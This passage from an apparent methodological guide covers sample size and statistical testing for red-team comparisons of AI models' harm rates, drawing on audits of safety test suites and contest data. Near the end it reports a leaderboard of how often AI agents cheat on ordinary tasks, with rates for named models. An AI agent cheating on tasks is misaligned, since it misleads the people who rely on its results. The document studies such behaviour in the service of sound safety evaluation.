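The remedy is to simulate the study and analyse each simulated result with an exact test, which uses the probabilities of the actual counts. The best known, Fisher's exact test, takes the total number of harmful outputs as given and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the models' harm rates were equal. With equal numbers of attempts, this is nearly the same as assigning each harmful output to a model by coin toss. The probability that all the harmful outputs come from one model, whichever model produced them, is about 6% for five outputs and falls to a significant 3% or so for six.

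Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, set out a general procedure for calculating power by simulation, with extra steps for errors of sign and magnitude. For two harm rates, it works as follows:

1. Choose the number of attempts per model, the two assumed harm rates and the test.
2. Draw a random count of harmful outputs for each model from a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for that number of attempts and that harm rate.
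3. Apply the test to the two counts. Record whether the result is significant, which model did better, and by how much.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Calculate power as the share of results that are significant, then work out the Type S risk and the exaggeration ratio from those significant results alone.
6. If power is too low, increase the number of attempts and start again.

In step 5, Card and colleagues count a significant result towards power only if it has the correct sign. In the running example with 500 attempts, this would lower the formula's power estimate from 9.3% to 8.7%, but it makes no visible difference in larger studies.

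With ten thousand repeats, the power estimate is accurate to within about half a percentage point. The estimate of Type S risk is less precise because it uses only the significant results. At 9% power, only about 900 of the simulated studies would be significant, and perhaps 50 of those would have the wrong sign. A planner who needs a more accurate figure can run more repeats with little extra compute, because no model has to answer any prompts.

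For the fall from 1% to 0.5% with 520 attempts, Fisher's test has about 7% power, half what the formula predicts. In the running example with 500 attempts, its power is about 6%, compared with the formula's 9%. The gap shrinks as the counts grow. A standard correction for Fisher's test raises the requirement from 10,800 attempts per model to about 11,200, so the simple formula is good enough for a first plan of that size.

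Fisher's test loses power because few splits are possible with small counts, so the test often requires a more extreme split than the 5% standard does. Alternatives such as Boschloo's and Barnard's tests treat the total number of harmful outputs as random instead of fixed, which makes them less strict while still keeping false positives at or below 5%. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) cites a broad comparison of such tests in which Barnard's had the most power on average and Boschloo-type tests were among the next best.

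No test is best for every pair of rates, though. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) points out that a badly chosen alternative can have less power than Fisher's exact test. The team should therefore choose its test before seeing any results and use that test in its simulations.

### The power of existing test sets

The procedure from Card and colleagues was part of a wider study of whether language processing experiments were large enough. They looked at GLUE, a collection of tasks that researchers then used to rank models. In one task, MRPC, a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC had 1,725 test items, and the best model at the time got 92% right. A new model would have needed a gain of 2.4 percentage points for 80% power, based on the same kind of two-rate calculation as above. Papers that claimed a new record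 on MRPC reported an average gain of about 0.6 points.

Card and colleagues also estimated that only 46% of 57 published claims of improvement on GLUE tasks had adequate power. They predicted each true effect from the other published gains, so if those gains were exaggerated, the real share was probably lower.

Power analysis has since become standard advice for people who test AI systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, recommends running one before commissioning any evaluation, and suggests basing the sample size on a pilot and adding a margin. In a red-team study, however, a pilot can supply only the baseline rate.

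The most direct evidence on safety tests comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July 2026 audit of eight widely used test suites. Kaur asked how likely each suite would be to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and simulated 8,000 studies for each combination of sample size and harm rates. None reached 80% power. The table shows the four suites for which Kaur gives exact figures at these rates.

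| Test suite | Prompts | Power in Kaur's audit (one-sided test) | Power in a two-sided test (normal formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 10% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 15% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 47% |

Kaur used a one-sided test, which has more power than a two-sided test to detect an improvement but cannot detect a training change that made a model more harmful. Reaching 80% power takes 3,679 attempts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test. By the formulas above, significant results from a two-sided test would overstate the halving nearly fourfold at XSTest's size and by about half at SafetyBench's.

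Kaur assumed harm rates based on published estimates and applied the same rates to every suite, so differences between the suites' figures reflect only the number of prompts, not the quality of the suites. Two of the four suites don't measure a harm rate. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit also treats all prompts as independent, which probably overstates the power of suites with many similar prompts.

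Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs. Its parent company, APIsec, sells security testing for software and AI systems and so may benefit if customers doubt the free public tests. But anyone can check the power figures from the prompt counts and the assumed rates, and the normal formula gives nearly the same results. Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks, and separately considers what they can establish about a single model, including for very rare harms.

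The assumed baseline makes a large difference. At a harm rate of 8%, which Kaur uses for common types of harm, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a halving of that rate. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the one-sided test, which needs about 430. A two-sided test needs about 550, so AdvBench would fall just short, with 78% power.

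## Deciding which risks the plan should control

The requirement of 10,800 attempts per model came from a power target alone, although the same formulas also gave the Type S risk and the exaggeration ratio. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and co-authors argue that planners have little use for either measure. Two of the co-authors, Enrico Toffalini and Gianmarco Altoè, had earlier promoted both measures and helped write software that calculates them. The others invited them to join so that the article would treat the measures fairly.

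### What power already covers

For a given significance test, power determines both the Type S risk and the exaggeration ratio. The article describes a doctoral student who can recruit only 20 people per group and expects a standardised effect of 0.4. That experiment has 23% power, a Type S risk of 0.3% and an exaggeration ratio of 2.06. A red-team comparison with 2,000 attempts per model, where training cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1.5%, has almost exactly the same power, and therefore almost exactly the same Type S risk and exaggeration ratio.

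Type S risk is also a poor guide to a study's quality, because it becomes negligible long before the study is good. At 33% power, only about one significant result in 1,000 has the wrong sign. The running example reaches 33% power at about 3,200 attempts per model, and a study of that size would still miss the improvement two times out of three. Type S risk can therefore be used to rule out hopeless designs, but not to confirm good ones. *Gelman's Type-S Error*, a blog post on the same dispute, goes further, arguing that adequate power is all a researcher needs to control errors of sign. Gelman replied in the comments that the post identified no error in the work, only a preference for different methods.

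Part of the dispute is over which denominator to use. Of every 1,000 studies with 500 attempts per model in the running example, about 92 are significant, and five of those have the wrong sign. Lakens and co-authors divide the five by all 1,000 studies, which gives 0.5%. That figure can never exceed 2.5% in a two-sided 5% test, however small the study. Gelman and Tuerlinckx divide the five by the 92, which gives nearly 6%. The first figure is how often teams that use the procedure get a significant result with the wrong sign. The second is more relevant to people who hear only about significant results, as readers of company announcements often do.

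### Testing against a minimum effect

Lakens and co-authors would rather replace the ordinary test, which checks only whether the data rule out a difference of zero, with a minimum-effect test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference too small to matter. Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, traces the idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 proposed testing against the smallest difference of practical interest.

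In the running example, suppose the developer regards any cut of 0.2 percentage points or less as too small to matter. The new training passes a minimum-effect test if the whole 95% confidence interval for the cut lies above 0.2 points. If the true cut is 0.2 points or less, including when the training made the model worse, the training will pass at most 2.5% of the time. This protects the developer from adopting either harmful or useless training.

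This protection requires a larger sample. If the true cut is 0.5 points, it exceeds the 0.2-point minimum by only 0.3, and 80% power takes about 30,000 attempts per model, nearly three times as many as the ordinary test. The planner also still has to assume a plausible true effect above the minimum, because if the true cut were exactly 0.2 points, the test would succeed 2.5% of the time at any sample size.

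A minimum-effect test doesn't prevent exaggeration either. With 10,800 attempts per model, the observed cut would have to reach 0.55 points to pass. Only 39% of studies would pass, and their average estimate would be about 0.68 points, a third too high. Estimates that pass the ordinary test at that sample size are only about 12% too high on average, because a smaller observed cut is enough.

### The critical effect size as a warning

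To address exaggeration, Lakens and co-authors prefer to report the critical effect size, the smallest difference that would be statistically significant. With 500 attempts per model, this is about 1.6 percentage points. Since the old model's harm rate is 2%, the new model's rate in the sample would have to drop below 0.4% to show a significant improvement. A planner can see that this is a demanding requirement without calculating an exaggeration ratio.

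*The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* (Perugini, Gambarota and colleagues, 2025) recommends calculating the critical effect size at the planning stage and asking whether an effect that large is believable. It also recommends the calculation for judging other people's studies that lack a power analysis, especially when the result was not significant. The calculation doesn't require an assumed true effect. For harm rates, it does require a rough baseline because the standard error depends on the rates, but the exact values matter little. With 500 attempts, the critical effect size is only slightly higher, at 1.74 points, if both rates are 2%.

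The critical effect size remains useful in very large studies, where the exaggeration ratio is close to 1 and no longer very informative. With a million attempts per model, a difference of 0.04 points would be statistically significant, and the team would have to decide whether a difference that small matters.

But a planner needs a plausible effect to compare with the critical effect size before it can serve as a warning. At 2,000 attempts per model, the critical effect size is about 0.8 points, which would not worry a developer who hopes for a full point. A developer who expects 0.5 points can divide 0.8 by 0.5 and see that any significant reduction will overstate the benefit by at least 60%. The exaggeration ratio puts the average overstatement at about 110%. Both calculations depend on the same outside evidence about the likely effect, although the planner can calculate the critical effect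 size itself before using that evidence.

### Gelman's reply

Gelman's September 2025 blog post *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* said that the value of Type S and Type M errors was mainly "rhetorical". Lakens, who had recently posted a preprint of the critique, wondered whether Gelman had stopped recommending them for regular use. In a reply that Lakens published, Gelman said he still recommended them. He explained that he had used "rhetorical" for any method that depends on strong assumptions, including p-values, and that he regretted the word.

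The reply explains that the measures describe what happens when people select results for statistical significance. Gelman's example is a well-known estimate that an early childhood programme raised adult earnings by 42%, which Gelman considers far too high because of such selection. Gelman's own work rarely involves selecting results this way, so it rarely includes the measures. Gelman recommends doing a design analysis before almost any study, and also simulating the study before collecting data. Power analysis is one kind of design analysis, which Gelman considers useful but potentially misleading by itself.

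Both sides want large studies, complete reporting and realistic expectations, but they disagree about what to do with a literature already shaped by selective publication. Lakens and co-authors recommend p-uniform, a method that estimates what an effect would have been without that selection. Gelman finds demonstrations of bias more convincing than attempts to correct it, and would go back to the unselected data. Lakens and co-authors concede that corrected estimates rarely match the results of unbiased studies.

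### When the exaggeration ratio should affect the sample size

Suppose 100 developers each test a training change that cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1.5%, with 2,000 attempts per model. About 23 of them get a significant result, with an average cut of about 1.05 percentage points. The other 77 get an average cut of 0.34 points. If only the 23 announce a figure, the public will conclude that this kind of training halves the harm rate. If all 100 publish their estimates, the average cut is 0.5 points, the true value, even though each estimate is noisy and about one in nine wrongly shows an increase.

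The exaggeration ratio matters to a laboratory that will report the size of a reduction only if it is significant. It matters much less to one that commits to publishing every estimate with its interval, though readers who pick out the largest estimates will still tend to pick exaggerated ones. A laboratory that can't make that commitment could choose its sample size to limit exaggeration. The table shows the sample sizes that different aims would require if the true reduction is 0.5 points.

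| Aim | Attempts per model | Power of the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of significant results have the wrong sign | 1,400 | 17% |
| Significant results exaggerate by 25% on average | 7,400 | 64% |
| 80% power | 10,800 | 80% |
| Significant results exaggerate by 5% on average | 15,400 | 92% |
| 80% chance of showing that the cut exceeds 0.2 points | 30,000 | over 99% |

Lakens and co-authors are right that the plan doesn't need a separate limit on Type S risk, because no sensible plan for this comparison would stop at 1,400 attempts, and so the limit would never change the sample size. They are also right that a planner could express the limits on exaggeration as power targets of 64% and 92%. But few planners would know that publishing an estimate of the effect calls for 92% power. The exaggeration ratio shows how much significant results would overstate the effect, including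 when the assumed effect is too optimistic. With 10,800 attempts and a true cut of 0.3 points, significant results would overstate the cut by about 60% on average.

### Dividing an estimate by the exaggeration ratio

The exaggeration ratio is an average over many hypothetical studies, but people sometimes use it to correct a single result. Lakens and co-authors cite an evaluation of Make-it-Right, a programme that aims to reduce rearrests. The evaluators calculated a ratio of 1.2 and suggested that their estimated reduction of 23.4 percentage points might really be 19.5.

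The running example shows why this fails. The true cut is 0.5 points, and the ratio at 2,000 attempts per model is 2.1. If one team observes a cut of 0.85 points and another observes 1.3, dividing by 2.1 gives 0.40 and 0.62. Neither result is 0.5 because the first estimate was 1.7 times the true cut and the second was 2.6 times.

The correction is also circular, because the ratio depends on the effect the planner assumed. If the planner assumes a cut of 0.3 points, the ratio rises to about 3.5, and the correction shrinks the same observed cut of 0.85 points to 0.25.

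A better method is shrinkage, which combines the estimate with outside evidence and gives the estimate less weight when it is noisy. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* recommends it for medical trials, where nobody knows the true effect or, therefore, the exaggeration ratio. Suppose the true effects of past training changes centre on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Shrinkage then reduces an observed cut of 1.05 points to about 0.6 in a study with 2,000 attempts per model, and an observed cut of 2 points to about 0.5 in a study with 500. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes this kind of correction as partial and warns that it depends on the outside evidence. If that evidence is too optimistic, shrinkage can make the exaggeration worse.

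### Calculating power from the observed effect

Another mistake is to calculate and report power after a study is finished, using the observed difference as if it were the true one. In 2018 an article in the *Annals of Surgery* proposed adding this calculation to the reporting guidelines for clinical studies. Gelman (2018), in *Don't calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size*, objected that the observed effect is so noisy that the calculation can drastically overestimate power.

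In the running example, with 500 attempts per model, the real power is 9%. A team that got 15 harmful outputs from the old model and 5 from the new one would calculate a power of about 62% from those counts. With counts of 10 and 8, it would calculate about 8%.

Researchers more often calculate observed power after a non-significant result, to argue that the study was too small to find an effect that may still be there. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, called that reasoning fundamentally flawed. Observed power only restates the p-value, because a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values always correspond to lower power. University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* gives an example in which a comparison of two groups of ten has a p-value of 0.72. By the normal formula, any study with that p-value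 has an observed power of 6% or 7%, whatever its sample size.

A power calculation is not wrong just because it is done after the study. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that "post hoc" means only that an analysis came later, and that earlier writers did not consider such power automatically invalid. In their retrospective analyses, Gelman and Carlin use outside evidence for the effect size instead of the study's own estimate. Lakens and co-authors reply that a sceptic can always assume an effect small enough to make a finished study look bad. A team can largely avoid that argument by writing down the effect size it assumes, and the evidence for it, before anyone has results.

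### What to write down in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Medical researchers have long registered their trials, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

Tests of language models need preregistration at least as much as studies of people do, because they are so easy to rerun. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite, depending on the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers. Someone who ran many versions and reported only one could have claimed any result in that range, and a power calculation for the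 reported version would have been meaningless.

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template have to report the exact model versions, the full prompts, the settings, and the judge's version and instructions. They also have to disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried before choosing one, and state the test, the threshold and the rules for excluding replies. Exclusions can easily affect a harm rate. In Gringras's study, 1% of about 63,000 replies were empty. That is twice the difference that the study in the running example is designed to detect, so a team that decided how to count empty replies after seeing the results could change its conclusion.

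For the running example, the statistical part of the plan could be this short:

- **Effect size:** a cut of 0.5 points from a baseline of 2%, based on three earlier rounds of training under the same test.
- **Smallest effect of interest:** 0.2 points.
- **Sample:** 10,800 attempts on each model.
- **Test and threshold:** a two-sided z-test at the 5% level.
- **Stopping rule:** nobody compares the models until the judge has scored all 21,600 attempts.
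- **Critical effect size:** about 0.35 points, or 38 fewer harmful outputs from the new model.
- **Reporting:** the estimate and its 95% interval, whatever they turn out to be.

The stopping rule prevents a common source of false results. If the two models were equally safe, a team that ran a 5% test after each fifth of the attempts and stopped at the first significant difference would find a difference about 14% of the time. Stopping early also exaggerates real effects. At the first of those five checks, a difference would have to be nearly 0.8 points to be significant, so a team that stopped there would overstate a 0.5-point cut by more than half. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* reports the same bias in Bayesian designs that stop early, and the bias grows as power falls. A team that wants to check partway through can use a sequential design, which sets stricter thresholds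 for each check in advance.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) preregistered three hypotheses in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a recent study of how well OpenAI could forecast a new model's misbehaviour. One hypothesis was that their method would predict better than assuming that rates stay the same. They reported that the data did not support it (p = 0.66). They also disclosed that they had changed their method after the model's release, though they fixed their forecasts after that change and before looking at the outcomes.

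Plans often change, and a team can list the changes. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical information, lists each registered analysis beside the one its researchers ran. They had planned to use no system prompt but added a generic one. Gringras found that one set of registered questions did not measure a safety property, registered a replacement, and kept the original questions as a control.

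*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter approach. Its researchers registered their protocol in March 2026 and committed to testing it on models that did not exist yet, so they could not tune the protocol to the results. A developer could similarly register the comparison before the new safety training begins.

### Reading the result against the plan

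With a plan like the one above, the team can interpret the result by comparing the 95% interval with zero, the smallest effect of interest and the planned effect. The table shows four possible results with 10,800 attempts per model. In each, the old model produces 216 harmful outputs.

| Harmful outputs from the new model | Observed cut, points | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.96 | The training helps, and by more than 0.2 points |
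| 170 | 0.43 | 0.07 to 0.78 | The training helps, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 190 | 0.24 | −0.12 to 0.60 | Unclear: the planned 0.5-point cut is still possible, and so is no cut |
| 225 | −0.08 | −0.46 to 0.29 | No clear effect, but the data rule out a cut of 0.5 points |

The last two results are both non-significant but should lead to different conclusions. With 190 harmful outputs, the team still doesn't know whether the training works. If the count is 225, the team has learned that the training falls short of what the earlier rounds suggested, though a cut of 0.2 points remains possible. To show that any effect is too small to matter in either direction, the team would need a much larger study, one that gives an interval entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 points.

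A result can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Gringras tested whether models become less safe when a program lets them reason in steps and use tools. Measured safety fell by 0.8 percentage points, which was statistically significant. But the drop was within the 2-point margin Gringras had registered before collecting the data, so Gringras reported it as both real and practically equivalent to no change.

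When a small study finds a significant effect, the effect's size calls for more caution than its direction. Suppose a team could run only 500 attempts per model and saw harmful outputs fall from 15 to 5. The interval for the reduction would run from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. If the old model's true harm rate is 2%, the reduction can't exceed 2 points, so the upper half of that range is impossible. The planned effect of 0.5 points is near the bottom. The team could reasonably say the training probably helps, but should not announce a 2-point cut.

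## Adjusting for repeated, related and paired attempts

The requirement of 10,800 attempts per model holds only if the attempts are independent, but few teams have that many unrelated attacks. They usually write a few hundred templates and generate variants of each, send the same prompt several times, or let an attacker keep adjusting its approach. A model's response to one version of an attack partly predicts its response to the next, so each extra attempt adds less information than an independent one would. If the sample size calculation doesn't account for this, the study will have less power than planned.

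Relatedness helps when the study tests both models on the same prompts, because the comparison becomes more precise and may need only half as many attempts.

### What counts as one attempt

The unit of analysis can be a prompt, a single response to a prompt, or a whole adaptive campaign, in which each probe depends on the replies to earlier ones. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends a hundred probes in such a campaign has run one trial, so counting the probes separately would inflate the sample size a hundredfold. To get a second independent trial, the team has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

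In public contests, the number of attempts can be far larger than the number of people making them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website with the company's safety test results, covers a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, and 2.8% of them succeeded. Those successes came from 1,179 people, who averaged about 133 each. For a claim about what other attackers would achieve, the number of people is a better guide to the sample size than the number of messages.

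The number of harmful results also has to use the same unit as the total. Kaur illustrates this with the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported that in four cases it gave a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive individual responses.

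The rate per prompt is still useful for judging the risk from an attacker who can retry, but it depends on how many responses the testers sample for each prompt. With ten responses per prompt instead of five, the same model would probably have had more than four flagged prompts. Two models' rates per prompt are therefore comparable only if the testers sampled the same number of responses per prompt from both.

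Anthropic also noted that one of the four prompts worked in about half of its sampled responses. When a typical prompt almost never works, such a high success rate is a clear sign that responses to the same prompt are related.

### The design effect

Suppose a team makes m attempts from each template. Each outcome has variance v, which is p(1 − p) for a harm rate p. If the outcomes were independent, the number of harmful outputs per template would have variance mv. If any two outcomes from the same template have a correlation of ρ (rho), each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρv:

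variance = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which related attempts inflate the variance. A planner multiplies the sample size required for independent attempts by the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts in a finished study by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

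At a harm rate of 2%, a correlation of only 0.1 between attempts from the same template means that if one attempt succeeds, another has about a 12% chance of success instead of 2%. With 25 attempts per template, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the required sample in the running example rises from 10,800 to about 36,700 attempts per model.

The table shows how the requirement changes with the number of attempts per template, if ρ stays at 0.1 and each model is tested on its own set of templates.

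| Attempts per template | Design effect | Attempts per model | Templates per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 15,100 | 3,020 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 36,700 | 1,470 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 118,000 | 1,180 |

Generating more variants reduces the number of templates the team has to write, but with fewer than about 1,080 templates per model, no number of variants would give the study 80% power.

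If the team went ahead with 10,800 attempts from 432 templates, those attempts would provide only about as much information as 3,200 independent ones. Power would fall to 33%, and significant results would overstate the improvement by about 70% on average. Those figures assume that the team uses the correct standard error. If it used the ordinary formula instead, it would find a significant difference between two equally safe models about 29% of the time, rather than 5%.

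Miller measured the effect of related questions on standard tests of ability. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one for MGSM, a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and three times the ordinary one for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 3.5 and 9. Anthropic's harmful-request test covers seven languages, so its ordinary standard error would also be too small if its requests are translations of one another.

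Estimates of ρ for attacks are scarce. One comes from *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), in which people and a language model rewrote statements to fool an automated lie detector. The resulting shifts in the detector's confidence had a correlation of about 0.22 among attacks on the same statement. A planner without an estimate can try several values. With 25 attempts per template, the running example needs about 23,700 attempts per model if ρ is 0.05 and 62,600 if it is 0.2.

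The design effect corrects only the variance. Kaur therefore warns against putting an effective sample size into an exact test or interval for counts, and recommends a model that represents the correlation between attempts directly, such as the beta-binomial. Outsiders can rarely make either correction. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found none that gave the information needed to estimate this correlation.

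### Testing both models on the same prompts

Some prompts are more likely than others to defeat any model. If each model faces its own random selection, one of them may get more of the dangerous prompts by chance. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their results prompt by prompt removes this source of error. If c is the correlation between the two models' outcomes on the same prompt, the variance of the difference for one prompt is:

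p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2c × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 cuts this variance from 0.0344 to 0.0174. The study then needs about 5,450 prompts, each sent once to each model. On average, about 48 prompts would defeat both models, 61 only the old one and 34 only the new one.

McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, leaves out the prompts on which the models agree and checks whether the other 95 split more unevenly than coin tosses would. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that includes this test among its paired tests. A team that collects paired data but analyses it with the ordinary two-rate test will lose most of the benefit of pairing.

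A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, though nobody has established it for harm rates. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. The variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Successive versions of one model may be more strongly correlated, but training that fixes old weaknesses and introduces new ones would lower the correlation.

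The running example would need about 8,700 prompts at a correlation of 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.8. A developer that has run the same attacks on several earlier versions can calculate the correlation from its records if it kept the result for each prompt.

A paired comparison still needs a design effect, applied to the differences between the models. If those differences have a correlation of 0.1 within templates of 25 prompts each, the requirement rises from 5,450 prompts to about 18,500. In the running example, the new training addresses role-play attacks, so the improvement will be concentrated in role-play templates, and differences within a template may well be similar.

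Adaptive campaigns are harder to pair because the attacker writes different prompts for each model. The two campaigns may share only a goal, so a planner should expect a lower correlation between their results.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

Each prompt has some underlying probability of producing harmful output from a given model. A study's results vary partly because it could have used other prompts, and partly because the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons has separate terms for the two sources. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, it is:

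n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of prompts, δ is the true difference between models A and B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses the team samples per prompt from A and B. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances among repeated responses to the same prompt, and ω² measures how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt.

In the running example, suppose that differences between prompts account for 60% of the variance in each model's outcomes. A prompt that has succeeded once would then succeed again about 61% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models, ω² is about 0.0036 and σ_A² + σ_B² is about 0.0138.

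| Responses per prompt from each model | Prompts needed | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,450 | 5,450 |
| 2 | 3,290 | 6,580 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,560 | 15,600 |

Compared with one response per prompt, collecting five reduces the number of prompts needed by almost two-thirds but nearly doubles the number of attempts. Adding a new prompt reduces the error from variation both between prompts and between responses to the same prompt, while adding another response to an existing prompt reduces only the second. If writing prompts takes no effort, the most efficient design is therefore to collect one response to each.

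Repeated sampling makes sense when good prompts are scarce, such as when specialists have to write them by hand. If writing a prompt costs ten times as much as running it once on both models, the cheapest design in this example uses about six responses per prompt and costs half as much as a design with one response per prompt.

Extra responses per prompt also help when the test set has a fixed size, but they can't fully make up for having too few prompts. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, power in the running example would be 14% with one response per prompt, 37% with ten, and about 48% with unlimited responses.

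That limit applies to claims about attacks in general. If a developer cares only about a specific list of prompts, such as jailbreaks that users have already posted online, ω² drops out of the formula. About 4,300 attempts per model would then be enough, or nine responses to each of the 520 prompts, but the result would provide little evidence about other jailbreaks.

Wang calls the variation between prompts "data noise" and the variation between responses "prediction noise". He measured both on many tests, including HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of these problems, a difference has to reach 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

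In paired comparisons, Wang usually found more prediction noise than data noise, which makes averaging repeated attempts valuable. But Wang did not study harmful outputs or correct for related questions, so a red team should estimate both kinds of noise from its own records.

Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, because this changes the model's behaviour and may just turn prediction noise into data noise. Wang saw this on a test of reasoning about code, where most of the noise was data noise at a low temperature and prediction noise at a high one, while the total stayed about the same.

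In a red-team study, a low temperature could also cause testers to miss harmful responses. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 5% of the time at the normal temperature might get a refusal every time at the lowest one, even though users would still face the 5% risk.

Repeated sampling also helps identify which attacks work reliably. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran 384 attacks 50 times each against GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, but others succeeded much more often, and single tries would have measured that difference poorly. For estimating the average harm rate, 19,200 different attacks run once each would have been more informative than 384 attacks run 50 times each.

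### Uncertainty from wording and judges

Running more prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only one judge and one wording of the judge's instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated standard errors that account for these choices in tests of safety and political ideology. The ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller, so they understated the real uncertainty by a factor of two to three.

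Larger samples can make such intervals more misleading. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and had language models judge the same answers. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average result across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Adding matches narrowed the intervals around a result specific to that judge and wording.

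Messing's safety data came from 141 model responses. Terms involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. A design costing 120 times as much as the original would reduce it by only another 5%.

These figures are for average scores, not for differences between two models. If one judge scores both models and treats them alike, part of the error cancels out, so a comparison may need a smaller correction.

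Some published intervals are narrower still because they reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. For example, Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, and its published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Messing's intervals, which also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, overlapped for all 16 pairs.

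### What 25 scenarios can support

Gray Swan's tracker also reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and its GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

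Each scenario contributes up to 4 percentage points to the score. Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of its runs of a single scenario, and Sol's 1.1% from cheating slightly more often in a single scenario. The 0.3-point gap is therefore no basis for ranking the two models.

Neon's 8.0% could mean it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or that it cheated occasionally in many. In the first case, the standard error would be about 5.5 points, and another set of 25 scenarios could easily have produced a score of 4% or 12%. In the second, the estimate would be much more precise. The average alone doesn't show which case applies, and more runs of the same scenarios wouldn't show how Neon behaves in new ones.

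The largest gaps are convincing even under the least favourable assumption. If Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, the standard error of its score would be about 10 points, but it scored nearly 55 points above Neon. The gap of about 7 points between Neon and Astra is harder to judge. Both faced the same scenarios, so a paired test is appropriate. The simplest one only counts the scenarios in which each model cheated more. For the difference to be significant, Neon would have to cheat more in at least six scenarios if Astra cheated more in none, or in at least eight if Astra cheated more in one. Publishing the rate for each scenario would let readers run this test.

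### Simulation with random effects

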